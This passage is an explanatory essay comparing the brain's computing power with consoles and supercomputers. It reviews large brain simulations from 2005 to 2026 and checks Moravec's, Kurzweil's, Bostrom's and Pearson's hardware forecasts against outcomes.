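The brain still communicates far more per watt than conventional machines. The most efficient computer in the small-network category of Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) followed 1.8 trillion links a second on 83 watts. AI Impacts estimates that a brain does between 40 and 1,400 times as much per watt, and its network is more than a thousand times larger.

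Neuromorphic chips are an attempt to close this gap using ideas from the brain. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026) that these chips keep memory close to the processing circuits and compute only when a signal arrives. Similarly, each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes, so the camera uses little power and can follow fast movement without blur. The Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors. Riaz expects such chips to work alongside graphics chips, which remain better at the dense arithmetic that most AI programs need.

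Putting memory next to the processors largely solves the bandwidth problem but not the capacity problem. Intel's Hala Point, a large research machine from 2024 that uses this design, has a total memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes a second, according to Intel. That is as much as about 36,000 PlayStation 5s and far more than the brain calculation requires. But Hala Point holds at most 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines, which together could draw 2 megawatts.

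Software can also reduce the need to move data. A data centre that runs a language model for many people at once reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all their conversations. A computer running a hundred identical copies of an artificial mind might share its reads in the same way. This would help less if the copies learned different things, because each would then need its own weights.

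A program might not need 100 terabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* discusses work by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, speaking or solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, 80 years come to about 3 gigabytes. The human genome, which contains the instructions for building the brain, holds less than 1 gigabyte. Together they would fit easily in a PlayStation 5's memory.

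But 10 bits a second measures what people do, and they may remember much more than they act on. The senses take in about 10^9 bits a second. If a person kept even a ten-thousandth of that, a lifetime would add up to about 30 terabytes, equal to the memory of about 2,000 consoles.

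## Brain simulations on real computers

Researchers have run networks the size of a human brain since 2005, so we can compare the estimates with measured running times. A brain simulation moves forward in small steps, usually of a millisecond or less. At each step, the program updates every neuron and delivers any new spikes. Researchers usually measure speed by the computing time needed to simulate one second of brain activity. A simulation that takes one second runs in real time, and very few large simulations come close to that speed.

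### Storing the connections or regenerating them

Eugene Izhikevich, whose 13-operation neuron model Carlsmith used, finished the first human-sized brain simulation on 27 October 2005, five months after Pearson's interview. By his account, which a blog reposted as *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the network had 10^11 spiking neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, and ran on 27 processors of 3 gigahertz each. One second of brain activity took 50 days to simulate, 4.3 million times slower than real time.

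Memory was as much of an obstacle as speed. At one byte each, 10^15 synapses would fill a petabyte, far more than a 27-processor cluster could hold. Izhikevich's program therefore regenerated the connections at every step instead of storing them. This left nowhere to record changes to the synapses, so the network couldn't learn. A description from Izhikevich's institute, reproduced in Gruber (2013), confirms that this version of the model had no plasticity (changes in synapse strength).

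The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two kinds of regular wave that also occur in real brains, and clusters of neurons moved between active and quiet states. The network had no task to perform. The blogger who reposted the account was more interested in the opposite problem of how small, simple and slow a brain could be and still show intelligence.

A 3-gigahertz processor of that time could do about four 32-bit operations per tick, so the cluster's peak was 0.32 teraflops, or 3 per cent of a PlayStation 5's. At equal efficiency, one console would have needed about 38 hours to simulate the same second. Running the network in real time would have required 136,000 consoles, not far from the 97,000 in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking network.

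IBM did store the synapses, for a network about the size of a rat's cortex. Modha (2007) describes 55 million simple neurons and 442 billion synapses, which took up 8 terabytes of memory, or 18 bytes per synapse, on a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 32,768 processors. Unlike Izhikevich's, these synapses grew stronger or weaker according to the timing of spikes. Simulating one second of brain activity took 9 seconds if the neurons fired once a second on average, and proportionally longer if they fired more often. Modha presents the program as a tool for studying large networks and reports its size and speed, but doesn't report anything the network could do.

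In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann and Abigail Morrison used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion simple neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, with a combined peak of about 10.6 petaflops, the same as about 1,000 PlayStation 5s. It described the network as 1 per cent of the brain's. The simulation had 2 per cent of the brain's neurons and 1 to 10 per cent of its synapses, depending on which estimate of the brain's total is right. According to Medical Design Briefs, the purpose was to test the limits of the software and the machine, so the team was not trying to reproduce any behaviour.

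### A monkey's visual cortex on one graphics card

James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, both at the University of Sussex, ran the closest experimental test of what consumer hardware can do. They ran a model of a macaque monkey's visual cortex on a single graphics card (*Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, 2020). The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It covers 32 areas of the cortex but includes only a square millimetre of each, and its neurons have no branches.

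Storing one 32-bit number for each synapse would take 97 gigabytes, and the card, an Nvidia Titan RTX, has 24. Knight and Nowotny got around this with Izhikevich's old idea, which they call procedural connectivity. A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number, or seed, so the program gives each neuron its own seed. Each time the neuron fires, the program uses the seed to generate the same list of target neurons and synapse strengths, delivers the spike, and discards the list.

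Izhikevich had to generate the connections on computers that were too slow for the task. *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers* (Borfitz, 2021) reports that by 2021 graphics chips had about 2,000 times the computing power of those from 15 years earlier. In brain simulations, their arithmetic units also tend to sit idle because the chips spend so much time waiting for memory. Generating the connections uses these idle units and removes much of the waiting.

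The card took 6 minutes to set up the model. It then took 7.7 minutes to simulate one second of brain time in one state of the network and 8.4 minutes in another, which resembles the brain state of a resting animal. In 2018, one rack of an IBM Blue Gene/Q supercomputer took about 12 minutes to simulate one second. The rack has over 1,000 nodes and a peak of about 210 teraflops, 13 times the card's 16.3, but its nodes had to keep exchanging spikes. Knight acknowledged that newer supercomputers were faster, though he estimated that they used about ten times as much energy as his card.

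*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent time for the same model. With the synapses kept in memory on 32 Nvidia V100 cards, one for each area, one second of brain time took about 15 seconds. That equals about 480 seconds of work by one card, compared with 504 on Knight and Nowotny's single card in the resting state. Regenerating the connections therefore took hardly any more computing than storing them, on cards of roughly similar speed.

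A PlayStation 5 has about 63 per cent of the Titan RTX's peak speed. If it ran the same software as efficiently, and if the rest of the model fitted in its memory, it would take about 13 minutes to simulate one second of this monkey cortex, roughly as long as the Blue Gene/Q rack. A human brain with 10^14 synapses has 4,100 times as many as the model. At the same rate, one console would need 38 days to simulate each second of the human brain, and a real-time simulation would need 3.3 million consoles.

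A single console doesn't have enough memory to simulate the human brain, even with procedural connectivity, because that only saves the memory for synapses. The program still has to store the state of every neuron. One 32-bit voltage for each of 86 billion neurons takes 344 gigabytes, which would require the memory of 22 consoles.

The technique also works only because the model draws synapse strengths from a known random distribution, which lets the program regenerate them. If a synapse's strength reflected something the animal had learned, no seed would reproduce it, and the program would have to store the value. The purpose of copying a mind, as Pearson imagined it, is to preserve those learned values.

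Knight and Nowotny's results matched those from the supercomputer, but this only means that the two programs computed the same model. The model reproduces some statistics of spiking in a resting monkey. Although it represents the visual cortex, it was given no visual input and performed no visual recognition.

Smaller circuits run much closer to real time. A model of about 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, roughly what lies under a square millimetre of cortex, took a little over two seconds to simulate one second of activity on a single V100 GPU. According to *Building on models*, a 2025 review, this was slightly faster than the best supercomputer runs of the time.

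### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It had hardly more synapses than the monkey model, but each neuron was far more detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, which supplied the biological data, told GeekWire that each neuron was a tree of hundreds of compartments. The program computes the voltage in every compartment, so it can represent signals combining on a dendrite. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) reports that the model covers 86 connected regions and uses measurements from real cells and their connections.

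Simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also expected a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku.

He cautioned that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. The simulated mouse cortex had no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and only crude sensory input. An animation from the Allen Institute shows it in a resting state. The simulation reproduced electrical activity in great detail but did not reproduce any behaviour.

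Other groups have chosen size over detail. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine, about as many of each as in a human brain. They used scans of brain structure to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to link the regions, but drew the individual connections at random. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold and the voltage drifts back towards rest between inputs.

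The program performed 24.44 petaflops, equal to the peak speed of about 2,400 PlayStation 5s. The 18,432 nodes it ran on have a combined peak of 2.2 exaflops, so it used about 1 per cent of their capacity. This was partly because the messages carrying spikes averaged only 357 bytes, while the network links need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. The researchers bundled spikes that were heading the same way. Because signals in a brain take time to arrive, the program could also send many spikes in the background before the receiving neurons needed them.

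These results don't show that 2,400 consoles could simulate a brain. Feng and colleagues report about 48 minutes of computing but don't state how much brain time the run simulated. If it simulated one second, it needed 7 × 10^19 operations for that second, and running in real time would take 7 million PlayStation 5s. If it simulated ten seconds, real time would take 700,000. The memory requirement is clearer. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have as much memory as 166,000 consoles.

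CerebroSim reproduced only some aspects of brain activity. The researchers ran the model in a normal and an epileptic condition and found more irregular, clustered firing in the epileptic one. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record. They also left out plasticity, because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

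Feng and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of similar size, the Digital Brain of 2024, which had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain did not store information on individual synapses. They want to store this information, and project that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has.

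Futurism overstated the result when it reported that the team had "demonstrated" this scale-up. The largest networks that Golosio and colleagues simulated had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics processors of another supercomputer, Leonardo. To estimate what larger networks would require, they had four processors each build only the share of the network it would hold in a full run, without simulating any activity. This is a sensible way to check whether a network will fit in memory, but it can't show how fast the network would run or what it would do.

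### The fruit fly

Most connections in the human and monkey models are random, because nobody has mapped the real ones. But researchers, including a team at Google, have mapped the connections between the roughly 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly.

In September 2026, *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported that software engineers had made the map play the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. This is a kind of behaviour, which the much larger simulations did not produce. But flies have no neurons for pressing controller buttons, so someone has to decide which neurons receive the screen image and which ones count as pressing "fire". A good choice could account for much of the skill. If a developer also trains the software that translates between the game and the fly, the training could account for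 even more.

The engineers could separate these contributions with a simple control, shuffling the fly's connections while keeping everything else the same, including the numbers of neurons and synapses. If the shuffled network played just as well, the fly's specific wiring would not have improved the play. Without this comparison, the demonstrations show that a network built from the map can control a game, but not that it thinks like a fly or that a fly's brain is good at Doom.

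A PlayStation 5 could run a simple model of a fly's brain in real time, with plenty of room for more detail, so hardware is not the difficulty here. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes simulating an earlier map of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on the type of chip that Intel used in Hala Point. At 8 bytes per synapse, that map takes up 0.4 gigabytes, a fortieth of a PlayStation 5's memory. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second takes 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s, half a per cent of the console's peak.

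If such a model fails to behave like a fly, it is probably missing something. A wiring map doesn't directly record how strong each synapse is, how each type of neuron responds, or what neuromodulators are present. In *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, Agencia SINC makes the same point about the larger maps now under way in mice: understanding how a brain works takes much more than drawing its connections. The worm *C. elegans* is even better evidence, since its few neurons are fully mapped and easy to simulate, but biologists still don't fully understand how they produce its behaviour.

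The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working copy of a small animal's brain may be only several years away. Better measurements of real neurons seem likely to matter more for that goal than faster machines.

### Why the running times don't give a minimum

The table estimates the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time, based on five simulation runs. This may not equal the brain's own computing power. Each estimate is the machine's peak speed multiplied by how many times slower than real time the simulation ran, then scaled to 10^14 synapses. The Fugaku estimate uses the 442 petaflops from the TOP500 ranking, and the monkey cortex estimate uses the resting state.

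| Simulation | Times slower than real time | FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses in real time | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's human-sized network, 2005 | 4.3 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14,000 |
| IBM's rat-sized network, 2007, at one spike a second | 9 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 18,000 |
| K computer, 2013 | 2,400 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 24 million |
| Monkey visual cortex on one card | 504 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 3.3 million |
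| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 32 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 5.3 billion |

The first four rows differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, although all four runs used simple neurons. If running times measured something about the brain, these rows should roughly agree. Some of the difference comes from how often the modelled neurons fired, but much of it must come from the hardware and software. The monkey cortex gives a cleaner comparison because the same model ran on both machines. By this calculation, it needed 18 times as much computing power on the Blue Gene/Q rack as on the graphics card.

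Counting only the operations a program performs excludes idle arithmetic units. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation, less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's ranking speed. The figure for a human brain then falls from 5.4 × 10^22 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 87 million PlayStation 5s. This is a better measure of the computation this particular model uses, but it still doesn't measure how much a brain requires.

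One reason is that the model may compute things that don't affect what the brain does. Hundreds of compartments per neuron are useful for studying how epilepsy spreads through the cortex. But if a few compartments would produce the same behaviour, simulating the rest inflates the estimate.

The estimates can also be too low. All the runs in the table except IBM's left out learning or had no need of it, and the simple neuron models have no dendrites. If learning and dendrites matter, a simulation that included them would need more computing power, and the figures in the first two rows would be too low. A single model may both include unnecessary detail and omit something necessary. The mouse cortex simulation tracks voltages in every branch of a neuron but leaves out the chemicals that help to put a mouse to sleep or wake it up.

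Only behaviour can show which details matter in a brain simulation, and a model's size has made surprisingly little difference to what it can do. Spaun, a model that Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo reported in 2012, has 2.5 million neurons, fewer than the monkey cortex. It can recognise handwritten digits, remember lists of them, and write its answers with a simulated arm. Its designers worked out what each part should do and connected the neurons accordingly. Eliasmith told Scientific American that the complexity of a much more detailed model of rat cortex "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". But Spaun performs its tasks because his group built it to, so it doesn't show whether real brains work that way or how much more computing a person's other abilities would take.

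If someone built a simulation that behaved like a person in every respect, the computing power it used would be an upper limit on what is required. A better program might do the same with much less, as happened with the Super Nintendo.

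## Dated forecasts checked against the hardware

Pearson's remark about the PlayStation 5 was one of several forecasts of when a machine at a certain price would match a brain. Forecasters take an estimate of the brain's computing power and extend the trend in computing prices until a machine at that price reaches it. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so we can check the price trends even though the brain's computing power is still uncertain.

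The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second at each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

At 200 calculations a second each, 10^14 connections would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, equal to about 1,900 PlayStation 5s. The number of connections agrees with the lower modern count of synapses. At one calculation a second each, the total would be 10^14 calculations a second, or about 10 consoles.

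Kurzweil argued that even a large error in this figure would move the date by only a few years. A hundredfold error would move the date by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he expected, but by about twenty if it doubles every three years. The forecast dates therefore depend more on the growth rate than on the neuroscience.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

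Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1997. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he put it at 10^12 operations a second, a tenth of a PlayStation 5, and imagined wiring together a million Intel chips in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In 1997 he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. His forecast date hardly changed, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

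Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower estimate. He got an upper estimate of 10^17 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounding down.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | PlayStation 5 consoles | Machine and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 1 | $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 | A $499 console did it in 2020 |
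| Moravec, 1997 | 10^14 | 10 | $1,000 computer, 2020s | A $1,999 graphics card did it in 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower | 10^14 | 10 | Fastest supercomputer, 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper | 10^17 | 9,700 | Fastest supercomputer, 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 1,900 | Supercomputer, 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 1,900 | $1,000 computer, about 2020 | $1,000 bought two PlayStation 5s |
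| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 970 | $1,000 of computing, about 2023 | About a hundredfold short |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 | 10 | No new hardware date | Roughly met on publication |
| Pearson, 2005 | 2 × 10^14, on Sony's headline figure | 19 | PlayStation 5 | 5 per cent |

The supercomputer forecasts did well. Bostrom started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. Up to 2018 they doubled about every 15 months. He also warned that Moore's law, which he took to mean this steady doubling, probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he later assumed a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach his upper estimate before 2019, which they did.

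Hardware reached Moravec's 10^13 operations per second years before he predicted. His 10^14 forecast is harder to judge. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the card in the table, exceeds that figure at peak speed but costs twice what he allowed for a whole computer. His benchmarks tested memory and other parts of the machine as well as arithmetic, so using peak graphics speed makes his forecast look more accurate than it should. But the $699 PlayStation 5 Pro already performs three times 10^14 operations per second, if 8-bit operations count.

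Moravec's forecast was wrong about memory. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. At that ratio, a machine with 10^14 operations a second would have 100 terabytes, which was also his estimate of what the brain's synapses hold. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he decided to forecast speed alone. The PlayStation 5 has one byte for every 640 operations a second. At the old ratio, it would have about 10 terabytes of memory instead of 16 gigabytes.

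Kurzweil's dates for cheap hardware were the least accurate. In 2005 he halved his figure for the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives 10^16 calculations per second for a program that does what each brain region does, and 10^19, or 970,000 PlayStation 5s, for one that models the details of every neuron and connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that, by Kurzweil's own later data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of that.

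In 2024 Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain by a factor of 100, to 10^14, which removes the whole shortfall. The lower number is reasonable because neurons fire far less often than he had assumed. But if a forecaster can change the target that much after the date has passed, the forecast was never a precise test of anything about the brain.

### Why the PlayStation fell short

The PlayStation 5 went on sale 14 years after the PlayStation 3, so speed had to double every 25 months to achieve the hundredfold rise that Pearson needed. If each of the two generations after the PlayStation 3 had brought another 35-fold rise, the PlayStation 5 would have been more than 1,200 times as fast as the PlayStation 3.

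| What grew | Period | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise that Pearson needed | 2006–2020 | 100-fold | 25 months |
| PlayStations, by Sony's headline figures | 2005–2020 | 5-fold | 6 years |
| PlayStations, programmable arithmetic only | 2006–2020 | 23-fold | 3 years |
| Nvidia gaming cards costing $600–700 | 2006–2020 | 86-fold | 26 months |
| Supercomputers, per dollar | 2000–2020 | 3,400-fold | 20 months |
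| Best value in Kurzweil's data, per dollar | 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |
| Kurzweil's formula, per dollar | 2005–2023 | 220,000-fold | 12 months |

The supercomputer row compares Fugaku with a 10-teraflop machine that, according to Bostrom, IBM agreed to deliver in 2000 for $85 million. Carlsmith puts Fugaku at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion. Fugaku was 40,000 times as fast, but a factor of about 12 came from higher spending.

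Part of the PlayStation's shortfall comes from slower progress in chips. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so manufacturers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This largely stopped working around 2005. The PlayStation 2's main processor ran at 0.3 gigahertz, the PlayStation 3's at 3.2, and the PlayStation 5's runs at 3.5. The elevenfold increase in clock speed between the first two accounted for much of the 35-fold rise that impressed Pearson, and it could not be repeated. Designers had to add more arithmetic units instead, which take up chip space and use power.

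A console's price and power use are also nearly fixed. The PlayStation 3 cost $499 or $599 at launch, the PlayStation 4 $399 and the PlayStation 5 $499, and each had to run in a living room on no more than about 200 watts. The price also has to cover a drive, a main processor and a controller. Graphics cards have looser limits. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 did 0.35 teraflops on about 150 watts, while its RTX 3080 of 2020 did 29.8 teraflops on 320. The newer card is 86 times as fast, but only about 40 times as fast per watt.

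On these figures, Sony could almost have achieved the hundredfold increase that Pearson forecast by letting the console draw twice as much power and spending more of its price on graphics. But the 3080's flop count is inflated by what Cerny called "flopflation". Halving the count to allow for this leaves a 43-fold rise, and slower chip progress would then explain more than half of the shortfall.

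Consoles have not caught up since. The PlayStation 5 Pro is 62 per cent faster than the PlayStation 5, which came out four years earlier, but it cost 40 per cent more at launch. Speed per dollar therefore rose by only 16 per cent, or about 40 per cent after inflation, when it would have more than doubled at the rate of the previous 14 years.

Kurzweil's shortfall had a different cause, because his data are not tied to one type of machine. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

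10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. The formula gives 5 × 10^10 for 2005 and 10^16 for 2023, with the doubling time falling from about 14 months to 11. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. This implies a doubling every 16 months, which over 18 years left computing about 20 times more expensive than the formula predicted.

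The rest of the gap, roughly a factor of five, was there from the start. In his 2001 figures, Kurzweil assumed that computers would do the simple arithmetic of neural networks at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors could. Chip makers later built such hardware, and the best value in his 2023 data is a Google chip designed for neural networks. He also expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when transistors stopped shrinking. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but the processors in consumer machines are still mostly flat.

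### Fast machines, intelligent machines and conscious machines

These dates are for hardware, and Moravec and Kurzweil both expected human-level AI later. Moravec expected cheap hardware before 2030, and his *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 for a robot with a person's intellectual abilities. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil gave about 2020 for the hardware and 2029 for the software, and called processing power "necessary but not sufficient". Bostrom thought computers would be fast enough by 2024 at the latest, but in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 per cent.

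The two kinds of forecast can therefore fail separately. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged 42 per cent of those for 2009 true and 46 per cent false, and 24 per cent of those for 2019 true and 67 per cent false. Many of the early predictions that failed had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early. In a list printed by the German magazine Computerwoche, he also predicted that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025. By 2026 researchers had simulated networks of that size, but the connections were mostly random and the networks did not produce human behaviour.

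Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is a separate matter. Pearson predicted a conscious computer before 2020. AFP reported that he called consciousness "just another sense" and wanted computers to have emotions, so that an aeroplane's computer would be more afraid of crashing than its passengers were. Kurzweil expected people to accept machines' claims to be conscious, but held that no objective test could settle whether the claims were true.

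In a June 2009 article in Times Higher Education, Pearson still forecast conscious machines by 2020. He now based this on faster reverse engineering of the brain as well as exponential progress in technology. Greg Michaelson of Edinburgh replied in a letter to the magazine that Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and that AI was still a long way off. He thought the main problem was giving machines an understanding of what words refer to in the real world, and complained that universities were cutting the linguistics courses that might help.

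Michaelson was right about the date. In 2020 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote fluently but made elementary mistakes, and AI was superhuman only at narrow tasks such as chess and Go. There was no good evidence that any machine was conscious. But his remedy seems to have been wrong, because language models improved mainly through companies training larger networks on more text, with little help from linguistics.

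By late 2026, the best AI systems can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person days, answer specialist questions in most sciences, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are less reliable at long, open-ended work, and robots still lack a person's dexterity. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on which abilities the definition includes, but Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 no longer seems far-fetched.

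In the data centres that run these systems, a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, a 2024 design, can do about 1.8 × 10^16 16-bit operations a second. About 1,700 PlayStation 5s could do the same number of 32-bit operations. The server's speed is close to Kurzweil's original figure for a brain, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars instead of the $1,000 he forecast. The match is little evidence about brains, since one server can hold conversations with many people at once and the largest models may need several servers.

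### Whether hardware sets the pace

Hardware forecasts matter for AI only if faster machines lead to better programs. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser in the 1970s, thought existing computers were already fast enough. He joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that many people accepted his hardware forecast but doubted that the software would follow.

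Moravec answered that AI researchers had never had the computing power they needed. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those used for AI stayed at about a million instructions a second. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people instead of buying faster machines. After 1990 the power available to each researcher began to double every year, and programs that read print and recognised speech soon followed.

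Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If computing power was the only limit, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through this idea using an example with 1,000 researchers, each costing as much as a workstation, and computing prices that halve every year. If the researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, firing half and giving the others machines twice as fast brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time.

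Hanson replied that the model needed an estimate of how many discoveries AI required and how much each would cost. Without that estimate, the model can't show whether computers or ideas are the main limit. Moravec had already conceded that ideas would become the bottleneck if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers.

The growth of AI since 2012 provides a better test. That year, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network of about 650,000 units. They trained it with backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection, which had been well known since 1986. In 1998 Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. The method scaled very well once researchers had fast graphics cards, a million labelled photographs, and some improvements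 to the network's design. In a review of Kurzweil's latest book, the Cato Institute also attributes the rise of neural networks in the mid-2010s to hardware that made computing and training examples affordable.

AlexNet trained for five or six days on two $500 gaming cards, which could perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in that time at peak speed. A PlayStation 5 could do that many in under two days. GPT-3's training, eight years later, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which the console would need 970 years to perform. That is 200,000 times as many operations as AlexNet's training, while gaming cards at roughly the same price became only about 19 times as fast. Most of the increase came from companies buying many more chips and running them for longer.

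This supports Moravec and Kurzweil on the main point. Researchers got much better results from methods related to those of the 1980s by using far more computing power. Carlsmith explains that hardware can substitute for programming skill because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write directly. It is much harder now to argue, as McCarthy did, that the computers of the 1970s were sufficient and only theory was missing.

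The critics still have a good case against using a machine's speed to forecast what it can do. The PlayStation 4, released in 2013, was fast enough to run a model better than GPT-3, but no such model that could run on it existed until the 2020s. Until then, the obstacle was software, though partly because there weren't enough computers to train it. Progress in software also depended on new ideas. OpenAI's 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of training image-recognition networks took seven years, so software for that task was improving faster than gaming cards were.

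Kurzweil also expected the software to come from scanning brains and copying their design. Today's leading systems are instead large networks trained on text and other data. His date for human-level AI has held up better than the hardware forecast behind it, largely because companies spent billions, while he was counting on a $1,000 computer.

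## Whether the brain has a single computing power

The estimates so far translate the brain's work into a computer's arithmetic. One can also reverse the comparison and count the people needed to do a console's work. A person with pen and paper needs about eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, a rate of 0.002 operations a second. At 10.3 trillion operations a second, a PlayStation 5 matches the arithmetic speed of about 5 × 10^15 people, more than 600,000 times the world's population. But numbers that long need the console's slower 64-bit arithmetic, which lowers the figure to 3 × 10^14 people.

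Yet on Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, one brain equals 97 consoles. The two calculations differ by a factor of 5 × 10^17, whereas they would roughly agree if brains and consoles had different amounts of the same kind of computing power.

### Why imitation is expensive in both directions

If 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, about 5 × 10^16 arrive during the eight minutes the person takes to do one multiplication. These spikes help the person read the digits, remember the times tables, move the pen and keep track of what to carry. A synapse may do something like an addition whenever a spike arrives, but nobody can direct a chosen synapse to add two digits. The person has to use sight, memory and handwriting for every digit.

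The voltages at all of a brain's synapses change at the same time through physical processes, but a console imitating the brain has to fetch each synapse's strength from memory, add it to a total and store the result.

Two computer chips can differ in the same way. The MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in many early home computers, has about 3,500 transistors and adds two 8-bit numbers in two clock ticks. A PlayStation 5 can do the same addition in one operation, but it would need about 7,000 if it imitated the 6502 transistor by transistor, at one operation per transistor per tick. The 6502, in turn, has no circuit for multiplying floating-point numbers, so it has to build each multiplication out of simpler steps, which takes a thousand ticks or more. Each chip is inefficient at imitating the other, and neither result is a fair measure of what the imitated chip can do.

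News reports often make these comparisons without specifying a test. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to unveil a laboratory for a hypothetical AI system that "exceeds the powers of the human brain". In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025) called such a claim impossible to clarify and functionally meaningless. In physics, power is the rate at which something uses energy, and almost any working AI system uses more than the brain's 20 watts. So does a PlayStation 5, and a kettle uses even more. If "powerful" means clever, Burnett argues that cleverness is already hard to measure in one person.

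He is right about the phrase as worded, since no observation could show it to be false. His second point is weaker, because researchers can compare a person and a program on the same exam or programming job without a general measure of intelligence. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the task.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

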